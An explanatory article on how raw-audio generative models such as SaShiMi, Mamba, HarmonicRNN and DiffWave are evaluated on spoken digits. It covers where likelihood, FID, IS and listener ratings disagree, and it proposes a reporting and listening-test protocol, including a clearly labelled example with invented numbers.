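The two SaShiMi rows describe different models. Only the smaller one has listener ratings, so its quality rating of 3.29 should not be paired with the larger model's NLL of 1.873. Both have an FID of 1.99 although every other score differs, which could be a coincidence or a value copied from one table to another. *Poolformer* (Gallo Fernández, 2025), a thesis by one of HarmonicRNN's developers, lists a third size of SaShiMi, with 4.75 million parameters and an NLL of 1.891.

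The HarmonicRNN variant with the best NLL, 1.848, has no published FID or IS. Szewczyk and colleagues write that versions of their model achieved state-of-the-art results on all metrics, but they leave the larger Mamba out of their comparison. That model has a higher IS than HarmonicRNN (7.33 against 6.46) but a worse FID.

### Each measure judges different clips

Goel and colleagues used different audio for each kind of measure, so the numbers in a row of the table are not all measurements of that model's output.

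| Measure | Audio it judges | Share of the model's clips |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | Real test recordings | None |
| FID, IS, mIS and AM, autoregressive models | 5,120 generated clips, minus the 40% least likely and 5% most likely | 55% |
| FID, IS, mIS and AM, WaveGAN and diffusion models | 2,048 random generated clips | 100% |
| Listener ratings | The 50 clips per digit, out of 2,048, on which a classifier is most confident | 24% |

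For the autoregressive models, the researchers ranked the generated clips by the likelihood the model assigned them and removed those at both extremes. The least likely clips probably include a lot of noise, and the most likely ones a lot of silence. The researchers chose the two cutoffs on a separate set of 5,120 clips. They couldn't rank clips from WaveGAN or DiffWave this way because those models provide no exact likelihood.

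This filter can raise the IS substantially. For example, an autoregressive model and a GAN could both generate noise 35 percent of the time and perfect digits, evenly spread across the ten classes, the rest of the time. If the autoregressive model assigns its noise the lowest likelihoods, the filter removes all of it and the IS is close to 10. The GAN's noise remains, and if the classifier gives it an equal probability of being each digit, the GAN's IS is $10^{0.65}$, or about 4.5.

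Filtering is a valid way to generate speech, and anyone with an autoregressive model can do it by generating 1.8 times as many clips as they need. The FID and IS then measure the model together with its filter, while the NLL measures the model alone. The filter may also discard realistic clips, because loud background noise takes many bits to encode and many real SC09 recordings contain it.

For the listening test, Goel and colleagues generated 2,048 new clips without the likelihood filter and used the classifier to select 500. If a model produces clear digits in only a quarter of its clips, spread evenly over the ten words, the classifier could still fill the selection with clear digits. If it identifies them correctly, listeners hear only those clips and would rate the model the same as one that produces clear digits every time.

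*Mamba* reports that it "largely" followed SaShiMi's generation protocol, but doesn't make clear whether that included discarding clips. Szewczyk and colleagues computed FID and IS with Goel and colleagues' code and don't mention discarding any. *Mamba* concludes that its small model outperforms much larger GAN and diffusion models, but this could be partly because only the autoregressive models' clips were filtered. Neither paper reports a listening test that would show whether people agree.

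### Same order, very different steps

SampleRNN, WaveNet and the smaller SaShiMi rank in the same order on every measure in the table. If these were the only published results, NLL would appear to predict listeners' preferences well.

For these models, the size of an improvement in negative log-likelihood (NLL) is a poor guide to how much listeners prefer the better model. Going from SampleRNN to WaveNet lowers the NLL by 0.117 bits and raises the quality rating from 1.18 to 1.59. Going from WaveNet to SaShiMi lowers the NLL by 0.034 bits and raises the rating from 1.59 to 3.29. The rating rises about 14 times as much per bit in the second step as in the first.

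The listeners also labeled each digit, and Goel and colleagues compared their labels with the classifier's using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With 50 clips for each of the ten digits, $p_e$ is 0.1. The published kappas of 0.321 for SampleRNN, 0.408 for WaveNet and 0.832 for SaShiMi correspond to agreement on 39, 47 and 85 percent of clips. Agreement on real recordings is 93 percent.

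WaveNet's digits were mostly unrecognizable even after the classifier had picked the best ones, while SaShiMi's were mostly recognizable. This is probably because WaveNet's quarter-second context is too short to cover many spoken digits, while SaShiMi trains on the whole clip. Context that identifies the word being spoken improves likelihood only slightly, but it determines whether the clip forms a word. Selecting the best clips probably also widened the gap in ratings, because a model that produces good digits only about a quarter of the time can still fill the listening test with them.

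Hazy Research, the Stanford group that developed SaShiMi, has fifty clips from each of these models on its *sashimi examples* page. The clips convey the difference much better than the figure of 0.034 bits does.

### A larger Mamba with a worse NLL

The larger Mamba has four times as many parameters as the smaller one and a slightly worse NLL, 1.860 against 1.852. Yet it does better on all four scores computed from generated clips. For example, FID falls from 0.94 to 0.67 and IS rises from 6.26 to 7.33.

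*Mamba* attributes the worse NLL to overfitting. SC09 is small, and training went through it about 100 times. The large model's NLL worsened significantly, while the automatic scores of its clips kept improving throughout training. Stopping training when the test NLL was lowest would have produced a model with worse FID and IS scores.

Overfitting can raise a model's NLL without making its audio sound worse, because it makes the model overconfident. Suppose the next audio sample is equally likely to take either of two levels, and an overfitted model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its average NLL for that sample is 1.32 bits, compared with 1 bit if it gave them equal probabilities. But the model still generates one of the two levels that occur in real audio, so the clip may sound fine.

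The improved scores might also reflect copying from the training data. Makarov and Gerkmann point out that the standard SC09 scores use the training recordings as their reference, so copying would improve FID. *Mamba* doesn't report a check for copying, such as the nearest-neighbor distances that Donahue and colleagues measured. Wholesale copying seems unlikely, since replaying the training set would give an FID of 0.00 and an IS of 8.56, but partial copying would also improve both scores.

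*Mamba* also compares six models of about 6 million parameters each that differ only in layer type. The outer layers work close to the waveform, and the center layers on a pooled sequence of 1,000 steps. "S4" is the layer type in SaShiMi, and "attention" is the type in a transformer.

| Outer layers | Center layers | NLL | FID | IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | Attention | 1.859 | 1.45 | 5.06 |
| S4 | S4 | 1.867 | 1.43 | 5.42 |
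| S4 | Mamba | 1.859 | 1.42 | 5.71 |
| Mamba | Attention | 1.850 | 1.37 | 5.63 |
| Mamba | S4 | 1.853 | 1.07 | 6.05 |
| Mamba | Mamba | 1.852 | 0.94 | 6.26 |

The rank correlation, where 1 means that two measures rank the models identically, is 0.72 between NLL and FID, 0.52 between NLL and IS, and 0.94 between FID and IS. The close agreement between FID and IS isn't surprising, because both use the same classifier and the same clips.

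Six models are far too few to show how well NLL predicts the other scores. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.72 or stronger, in either direction, would still occur about 12 percent of the time, and one of 0.52 or stronger about 30 percent of the time. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.72 runs from about −0.3 to almost 1. The correlations are also sensitive to small changes in NLL. If the model with the lowest NLL had scored 1.854 instead of 1.850, the correlation between NLL and FID would have been 0.90.

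Most of the agreement between NLL and FID comes from one design choice, whether the outer layers use Mamba or S4. All three models with Mamba in the outer layers beat all three with S4 there on both measures. Among the three with Mamba in the outer layers, the model with the best NLL has the worst FID.

### The pooling experiment

The sharpest disagreement comes from Szewczyk and colleagues' experiment with pooling in HarmonicRNN. They kept 36 layers in total and varied how many processed a shortened sequence.

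The standard model uses pooling to shorten the sequence four times, by factors of 2, 4, 4 and 5. Eight of its 36 layers run at the full rate of 16,000 steps per second, and the innermost four run at 100 steps per second. A second version pools once, by a factor of 2, with 24 layers at the full rate and 12 at half that rate. The third has no pooling, so all 36 layers run at the full rate.

The NLLs are 1.854, 1.853 and 1.852, a range of 32 bits per clip. The FIDs are 0.46, 6.85 and 2.95. Judged by NLL alone, pooling would seem only to save time, nearly doubling training speed and more than doubling generation speed.

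The version with one pooling layer has a much better NLL than WaveNet (1.853 against 1.925), but a worse FID (6.85 against 5.08) and IS (2.03 against 2.27). The version without pooling has the same published NLL as the smaller Mamba, but about three times the FID.

Across the other seven autoregressive models in the first table with both scores, the rank correlation between NLL and FID is 0.88. Adding these two versions lowers it to 0.37. The exact figures mean little, because the three papers may have selected clips differently, but the drop shows how much the apparent agreement depends on which models are published.

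Nobody has established why pooling has this effect. The following explanations are hypotheses, and more than one could be true.

**Pooling may improve whole words but weaken local detail.** Most of the standard model's layers work on shortened sequences, so it can devote more of its capacity to how a whole digit unfolds. The versions with more full-rate layers may predict fine detail slightly better and words much worse. These effects could cancel in the NLL, since picking a new digit every tenth of a second would add at most 33 bits per clip in the earlier example. Gallo Fernández's results suggest a similar split, with deep layers handling long-range structure and shallow layers handling short-term features. But if this explanation were right, a little pooling should help a little, and the version with one pooling layer did worse than the version with none.

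**The models without much pooling may be worse at recovering from their own errors.** Information about the start of a digit has to survive thousands of updates in a full-rate layer, but fewer than 100 in the innermost layers of the standard model. Small errors in generated audio might disturb the full-rate layers more, and NLL wouldn't measure this. The simple kind of instability that Goel and colleagues found in S4 is an unlikely cause, because HarmonicRNN's recurrent layers use a formula that keeps the state bounded. One way to test the error-recovery explanation would be to give each model the first half of a real recording and see how much better its continuation is than a clip it generates from nothing.

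**The NLL and the clips may come from different points in training.** Gallo Fernández reports that pooling prevents overfitting, but the NLL of another variant, which lacks the gates that control each layer's output, rose from 1.859 at its best checkpoint to 2.264 at the end of training. Szewczyk and colleagues publish a single NLL for each pooling version and don't say which checkpoint it comes from. If the NLL comes from the best checkpoint and the clips from the last one, an unstable run could have an excellent NLL and terrible clips. Overfitting alone is a weaker explanation, since the overfitted Mamba's clips got better.

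Chance may explain part of it. The paper gives one result for each version, so it's unclear how much FID would change if someone trained the same model again. This is worth checking because, oddly, one pooling layer did worse than none. But the gap between 0.46 and 6.85 seems too large to be chance alone.

Szewczyk and colleagues conclude that pooling is necessary for clips to sound coherent over a long timescale. Their results make this plausible, but the numbers come from a digit classifier applied to one-second clips. The experiment did not include listeners or long pieces of music.

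### WaveGAN against SaShiMi

WaveGAN has a higher IS than the smaller SaShiMi, 4.90 against 4.12, and also does better on mIS and AM. But listeners preferred SaShiMi, rating it 3.29 against WaveGAN's 2.98 for quality and 3.53 against 3.27 for ease of understanding. They found the two models' speakers about equally diverse.

IS may favor WaveGAN while listeners prefer SaShiMi because IS covers most of a model's output, and the listeners heard only the clips that the classifier found clearest. SaShiMi could fail more often than WaveGAN and still sound better when it succeeds. WaveGAN's faults may also annoy people without confusing a digit classifier. Agreement between listeners and the classifier was almost the same for the two models, with kappas of 0.840 for WaveGAN and 0.832 for SaShiMi. The likelihood filter can't explain why IS favors WaveGAN, because only SaShiMi's clips went through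 it. The filter presumably helped SaShiMi, or the researchers would have chosen different cutoffs, so the disagreement might be larger without it.

The larger SaShiMi has an IS of 5.13, slightly above WaveGAN's, so the disagreement may have disappeared with that version, but this can't be checked without ratings for it.

FID does rank these two models as listeners do, but the scores are close (1.99 for SaShiMi and 2.03 for WaveGAN). It also puts all six models in Goel and colleagues' main comparison in the same order as the quality ratings. However, the size of a difference in FID is a poor guide to the size of the difference in ratings. DiffWave's FID is 1.92, only 0.07 better than SaShiMi's, but listeners rated its quality 0.74 points higher.

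### Diffusion models and real speech

Goel and colleagues also compared seven diffusion models, which differ in the network inside DiffWave, the network's size and how long it was trained. The networks normally process the whole clip at once, but one version of SaShiMi uses only earlier audio.

| Network inside DiffWave | Parameters (millions) | Training steps | FID | IS | mIS | Quality | Speaker diversity |
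|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaShiMi | 23.0 | 800,000 | 1.42 | 5.94 | 69.17 | 4.20 | 3.28 |
| WaveNet | 24.1 | 1,000,000 | 1.92 | 5.26 | 51.21 | 4.03 | 3.45 |
| SaShiMi | 23.0 | 500,000 | 2.08 | 5.68 | 51.10 | 3.99 | 3.38 |
| SaShiMi | 7.5 | 500,000 | 1.70 | 5.00 | 40.27 | 3.83 | 3.34 |
| WaveNet | 24.1 | 500,000 | 2.25 | 4.68 | 34.55 | 3.53 | 3.30 |
| SaShiMi, past only | 7.1 | 500,000 | 2.70 | 3.62 | 17.96 | 3.08 | 3.26 |
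| WaveNet | 6.8 | 500,000 | 4.53 | 2.80 | 9.02 | 1.85 | 3.03 |

Within this family, the automatic scores rank the models much as the quality ratings do, with rank correlations of 1.00 for mIS, 0.96 for IS and 0.89 for FID. Although mIS is supposed to measure diversity, its rank correlation with listeners' diversity ratings is only 0.64. Most of the diversity ratings are too close together to rank reliably, but they do not support treating mIS as a measure of varied voices.

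FID agrees less well with listeners' ratings when the models come from different families. The SaShiMi diffusion model trained for 500,000 steps has a slightly worse FID than WaveGAN (2.08 against 2.03), but listeners rated its quality a point higher. Neither model's clips went through the likelihood filter, so the filter doesn't explain the disagreement.

Listeners rated the fully trained diffusion model with SaShiMi higher in quality than real recordings, 4.20 against 4.04, but its FID and IS are both far from the values for real recordings. Taken at face value, the ratings would mean that generating spoken digits was a solved problem in 2022.

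That reading is doubtful because listeners heard roughly the best quarter of the model's output, as judged by the classifier, while FID and IS were computed on all of it. The real recordings, made on phones and laptops, also had background noise, so a model could beat them on sound quality by leaving the noise out.

The difference of 0.16 between the two ratings may not be reliable. It looks significant given each rating's published interval of ±0.06, but widening the intervals by the factor of 2.8 that Camp and colleagues found would make them ±0.17, and the difference could then easily be due to chance.

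Goel and colleagues describe this model as the new state of the art on all quantitative and qualitative metrics, but listeners rated its diversity at 3.28, below plain DiffWave at 3.45 and real speech at 3.59. The intervals for these ratings are wider, at about ±0.1, so the loss of diversity compared with DiffWave is also uncertain.

Makarov and Gerkmann later scored published clips from the same two diffusion models. They label the SaShiMi version of DiffWave just "SaShiMi", but its 23.0 million parameters identify it as the diffusion model. SCOREQ, which predicts listener ratings, scored plain DiffWave slightly higher, at 2.85 to 2.79. Real listeners had preferred the SaShiMi version, which also had the better (lower) FAD, at 1.84 against 2.59. The predicted ratings are also more than a point below the human ones, perhaps partly because the listeners heard only the most recognizable clips.

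Newer diffusion models have much better automatic scores. Makarov and Gerkmann's model has an FID of 0.17 when it generates speech without a digit label. It generates spectrograms, which a separately trained vocoder converts to waveforms, so its task differs from that of SaShiMi or WaveNet. Classifier guidance improved its FID to 0.03, close to the 0.02 of real test recordings, but worsened its FAD.

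## What a fair comparison of raw-audio generators should report

One raw-audio model can be better than another in several ways, and each way needs its own evidence. Modrzejewski and colleagues therefore start an evaluation from the claim a developer wants to make. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, a guide for reviewers of speech papers, similarly recommends checking that a paper's tests fit its claims.

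| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Better compression | Test NLL on the same recordings | Listener ratings, FID, IS |
| Cleaner sound | Ratings or direct preferences for sound quality | NLL, IS |
| Intelligible words | Several listeners writing down the word they hear | IS, sound-quality ratings |
| Long-range musical sense | Musicality ratings of long clips | NLL, FAD from a network that hears one second at a time |
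| Variety | Recall, ratings of whole batches, distances between a model's own clips | Ratings of single clips, mIS |

Intelligibility is hard to measure for unconditional digit models because there is no target word to check listeners' answers against. An evaluator can measure agreement between listeners instead. If three people each write "seven" for the same clip, it is probably intelligible, since random guesses among ten digits would all agree only about once in 100 clips.

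Listeners can judge musical structure only if the clips are long enough to contain it. Ratings of 16-second clips can't show whether a model's music returns to a theme after a minute.

### Should a comparison include likelihood?

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *A Proposal for Foley Sound Synthesis Challenge*, planned a competition for generating sound effects. They recommended against scoring the entries by likelihood because it often disagrees with perceptual quality and isn't available for some kinds of model, including GANs and diffusion models. They proposed IS and a version of FID that penalizes memorized training clips, followed by listener ratings of the best entries. *SingSong* (2023), which generates accompaniments for singing, also reports that NLL was a poorer indicator of listeners' judgments than FAD.

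Developers of autoregressive waveform models have kept likelihood as a metric. Gallo Fernández uses held-out log-likelihood alongside FID and IS, and Goel and colleagues count exact likelihoods among the main advantages of autoregressive models, partly because they allow lossless compression. Choi and colleagues themselves call likelihood a key metric for density estimation, meaning how well a model matches the distribution of the data.

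Likelihood can also reveal gaps that listeners would miss in generated clips. Suppose 2 percent of the test recordings have a particular accent, and one model needs 500 more bits than another to encode each of them. Few listeners would notice that the accent was rare or missing in the first model's clips. The average NLL would hardly show the gap either, rising by only 10 bits per clip, or 0.0006 bits per audio sample. It's therefore worth publishing the NLL of each test recording along with the average, so that readers can find the gap by comparing the two models on that accent.

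Choi and colleagues' advice makes sense for a competition that ranks many kinds of model by how they sound. In a comparison of autoregressive models, their second reason does not apply, and their first justifies adding a listening test but not dropping the NLL. If the comparison also includes a GAN, the GAN's NLL entry should be left blank.

### A reporting protocol

Each item below addresses a way in which two scores can differ even though neither model is better.

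1. List the recordings in the training, validation and test sets, and give the sampling rate and quantization. The name "SC09" isn't enough, since published descriptions of it differ by more than three hours.
2. Report the NLL with the context length, and say how the test divides recordings into chunks. Both can change the score without any change in the model.
3. Train each model with at least three random seeds and report every run. A single run can't separate the effect of a design from luck.
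4. Take the NLL and the clips from the same checkpoint, and say how it was chosen. Otherwise, a paper can combine the best NLL from one point in training with the best clips from another.
5. Give the temperature and any truncation or guidance. These settings change the clips but leave the NLL as it was.
6. State how many clips each model generated, how many the researchers discarded and why, and apply the same rule to every model. A likelihood filter fails this test if the comparison includes a GAN.
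7. Put unfiltered scores beside filtered ones. A large gap between them suggests that the model often fails, which matters to anyone who can't afford to generate extra clips.
8. Name the exact version of the classifier or embedding network and of the scoring code, along with the reference recordings and the number of clips. All of these can change the score.
9. Score real held-out recordings in the same way, after the same quantization. Their scores show roughly what a perfect generator would get.
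10. Check for copied training recordings.
11. Report variety separately. A good average rating is compatible with a model that produces very few different clips.

Item 9 can also reveal a problem with the measure. *AudioGAR* compares generated audio with real recordings that have passed through the same codec. The real recordings usually have the better (lower) FAD, as they should. But for the AudioX model on a set of everyday sounds, the generated clips scored 1.61 and the reconstructed real ones scored 3.49. Readers could not see this reversal in a table that gave only the generated score.

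For item 10, the distance from each clip to its nearest training recording is a start, but it can miss shifted or noisy copies. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe a more direct test by MusicGen's developers, who gave the model the openings of training recordings and counted how often its continuations matched the originals. An evaluator could test a waveform model the same way, giving it the first half of each training and test digit to complete. If the continuations follow the originals much more closely for training digits, the model has memorized some of them.

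### Rules for the listening test

Listeners should hear all the models in the same test, because a clip's rating depends on the clips around it. They should also hear real recordings, both unaltered and after the 8-bit rounding, to show how much the rounding alone lowers the ratings. Listeners should rate each attribute of the audio in a separate question, and the paper should include the exact wording.

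*Good practices* also requires papers to report the number of listeners, clips per system and ratings per clip, along with the rating scale and the statistical test. It recommends equalizing loudness between systems, since volume affects judgments of naturalness. If the ratings come from software, the paper should call them "predicted MOS" to distinguish them from listeners' ratings.

Modrzejewski and colleagues' protocol adds a random playing order, hidden system names, and a confidence interval for the difference between systems. That interval should come from an analysis that treats both listeners and clips as random draws from larger populations. A simple version models each rating as

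$$y = \mu_m + a_r + b_c + e,$$

where $\mu_m$ is the average for model $m$, $a_r$ is the strictness of listener $r$, $b_c$ is the quality of clip $c$ compared with that model's average, and $e$ is everything else. This is called a mixed-effects model. *Absolute Quality Ratings of Speech Enhancement Systems by Listeners of Different Ages* (2026) uses one with random terms for listeners and source recordings, and names the software version and settings.

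*Good practices* instead recommends rank-based tests, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, because the step from 1 to 2 on a rating scale may not equal the step from 4 to 5. This concern is fair, but a rank test applied to all the ratings at once still treats them as independent, which is probably the more serious error. In the speech-enhancement study, transforming the ratings to allow for the limited scale led to the same decisions about significance, so uneven steps may matter little in practice.

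### How many ratings would detect a 0.2-point difference?

The answer depends on how much ratings vary and on the sources of that variation. Hsieh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* that listeners' overall ratings of seven music generators had standard deviations of 1.01 to 1.23 on a five-point scale. The calculation below uses an assumed standard deviation of 1.15, with the variance split into $\sigma_r^2=0.28$ between listeners, $\sigma_c^2=0.25$ between clips and $\sigma_e^2=0.79$ for residual variation. This split is also an assumption, and a small pilot test would give better values for a particular study.

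Suppose each listener rates equally many clips from both models, so that differences in strictness cancel. If $R$ listeners give each model $N$ ratings spread evenly over $C$ clips, the variance of the difference between the two MOS values is

$$\frac{2\sigma_c^2}{C}+\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{N}+\frac{\tau^2}{R}.$$

The last term allows for differences in taste: $\tau$ is how much the true gap between the models varies from one listener to another.

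For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the standard error can be at most 0.2/2.8, or 0.071, which means a variance of at most 0.0051. If tastes don't differ ($\tau=0$), the requirements are as follows.

| Clips per model | Ratings per clip | Ratings per model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | No number is enough | – |
| 120 | 14 | 1,690 |
| 200 | 3 | 610 |
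| 410 | 1 | 410 |

With 30 clips, the first term alone is 0.0167, more than three times the limit. Even with unlimited listeners, such a test could reliably detect only differences of 0.36 points or more. The YouTubeMix test used 30 clips with 20 ratings each, which raises the minimum detectable difference to 0.39 points under the same assumptions. SaShiMi's 0.40-point lead over WaveNet in musicality is just above that minimum.

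Adding new clips therefore helps more than collecting extra ratings of old ones. Collecting one rating per clip takes the fewest ratings, but it can't distinguish a bad clip from an unusual judgment, so Modrzejewski and colleagues want several people to rate each clip.

Listeners' tastes differ, and allowing for this with a modest $\tau$ of 0.3 raises the requirements. A reasonable design would have 60 listeners and 300 clips per model, with three ratings per clip. Each model then gets 900 ratings, and each listener rates 15 clips from each model. The variance is 0.0017 + 0.0018 + 0.0015 = 0.0049, just under the limit. A test with more than two models, or with a stricter threshold because of multiple comparisons, would need more.

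Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter reached a similar conclusion from real ratings in *Are we using enough listeners?* (2015). In data from a speech-synthesis competition, the significance of MOS differences became stable only with more than 30 listeners. More than 60 percent of the speech-synthesis papers they checked from one 2014 conference had used fewer than 20.

### A sample report with invented numbers

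Models A and B are imaginary autoregressive models of spoken digits, and every number in this example is invented. Both were trained three times on the same 16 kHz recordings, with 8-bit mu-law quantization and a one-second context. The ± values are standard deviations over the three runs. Each run generated 5,000 clips, sampled directly from the model's probabilities. The filtered scores exclude the 40 percent of clips with the lowest likelihood under each model. The listening test followed the design above, with unfiltered clips drawn equally from the three runs.

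| Invented results | Model A | Model B | Real test recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test NLL (bits per audio sample) | 1.850 ± 0.002 | 1.866 ± 0.003 | – |
| FID, all clips | 3.1 ± 0.3 | 1.2 ± 0.2 | 0.03 |
| FID, filtered | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 0.9 ± 0.1 | – |
| IS, all clips | 4.2 ± 0.3 | 6.1 ± 0.2 | 8.2 |
| IS, filtered | 6.3 ± 0.2 | 6.6 ± 0.2 | – |
| Sound quality (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.38 | 3.90 |
| All three listeners heard the same digit | 61% | 82% | 94% |
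| Recall, from a speaker-recognition network | 0.71 ± 0.02 | 0.58 ± 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Distance to nearest training recording (real test recordings = 1) | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A conclusion that these numbers permit would be:

> Model A predicts unseen digits better, using 256 fewer bits per one-second clip, and covers more of the voices in the test set. Model B produces a recognizable digit more often, by 21 percentage points (95 percent interval 14 to 28). The test did not establish a difference in sound quality (0.07 points in A's favor, interval −0.07 to 0.21). Filtering removes most of B's lead in FID and IS. The distance check showed no sign of copying.

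On these results, neither model is better overall. A is the better choice for compressing speech, and B for producing a clear digit on the first attempt. If discarding clips is acceptable, A may be nearly as good as B at producing digits, but a listening test on filtered clips would have to confirm this. The results don't show that the two sound equally good, because the interval for sound quality includes a difference of 0.2 points in A's favor.

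A would have ranked first in a paper that reported only NLL, and B in one that reported only unfiltered FID and IS.

### What papers report now

Recent papers follow parts of this protocol. In raw audio, Szewczyk and colleagues meet its requirements on likelihood and unselected clips, but not those on repeated training runs or listeners.

Papers often report Fréchet distances better. *An Octave-based Multi-Resolution CQT Architecture for Diffusion-based Audio Generation* (2025) gives the number and length of its clips (512 per model, six seconds each) and names the embedding network and scoring toolkit. Its reference recordings are test sets that don't overlap with the training data.

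Listening tests vary more. *LaDA-Band* (2026), a paper on generating accompaniments for vocals, gave every file a random name and had listeners rate three qualities separately. *Dasheng AudioGen* (2026) had 20 audio professionals each listen to 35 sets of clips, with a real recording in every set. It used paired Wilcoxon tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, and reported effect sizes based on each listener's differences between systems. This accounts for variation between listeners but not for uncertainty from the choice of clips.

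Silveira, Morais and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics*, examined 150 papers on music generation from a leading music-technology conference between 2020 and 2025. Most didn't give the exact questions they asked listeners, and only five had working links to their questionnaires. The team collected 284 questions, removed near-duplicates, and used software to sort the remaining 57 by similarity of wording into six groups, covering rhythm, melody, audio, composition, structure and lyrics. No listeners took part, so the groups show what researchers ask about, not which qualities people can judge separately. Still, shared questions for audio quality and long-term structure would make piano experiments easier to compare.

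Publishing the data helps too. Grötschla and colleagues released their generated clips and the listeners' answers, so other researchers can test new measures on them without running another survey.

The most complete current rules come from the 2026 competition that Hsieh and colleagues describe. Every team had to train its main model from scratch on the same music collection, and nobody could edit or hand-pick the submitted clips. The organizers computed FAD with a named CLAP checkpoint against 1,000 hidden recordings and published the code. They then ran a listening test. Listeners heard clips from the six finalists and the small MusicGen model together and answered four questions, including one on fidelity and one on musicality.

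The results still fall short of the protocol in two ways. Hsieh and colleagues publish scores only for the overall rating, which is one of the four questions, and the ± values beside those scores are standard deviations of the ratings. In the track for smaller models, the top two systems were rated 3.250 and 3.225. With at most 175 ratings per system, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.12 if the ratings were independent, which is about five times the difference of 0.025.

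In the competition, FAD and listener ratings also ranked one finalist and MusicGen in opposite orders. The finalist had a slightly better FAD, 0.557 against 0.574, but listeners rated it 2.01 overall and MusicGen 3.54.
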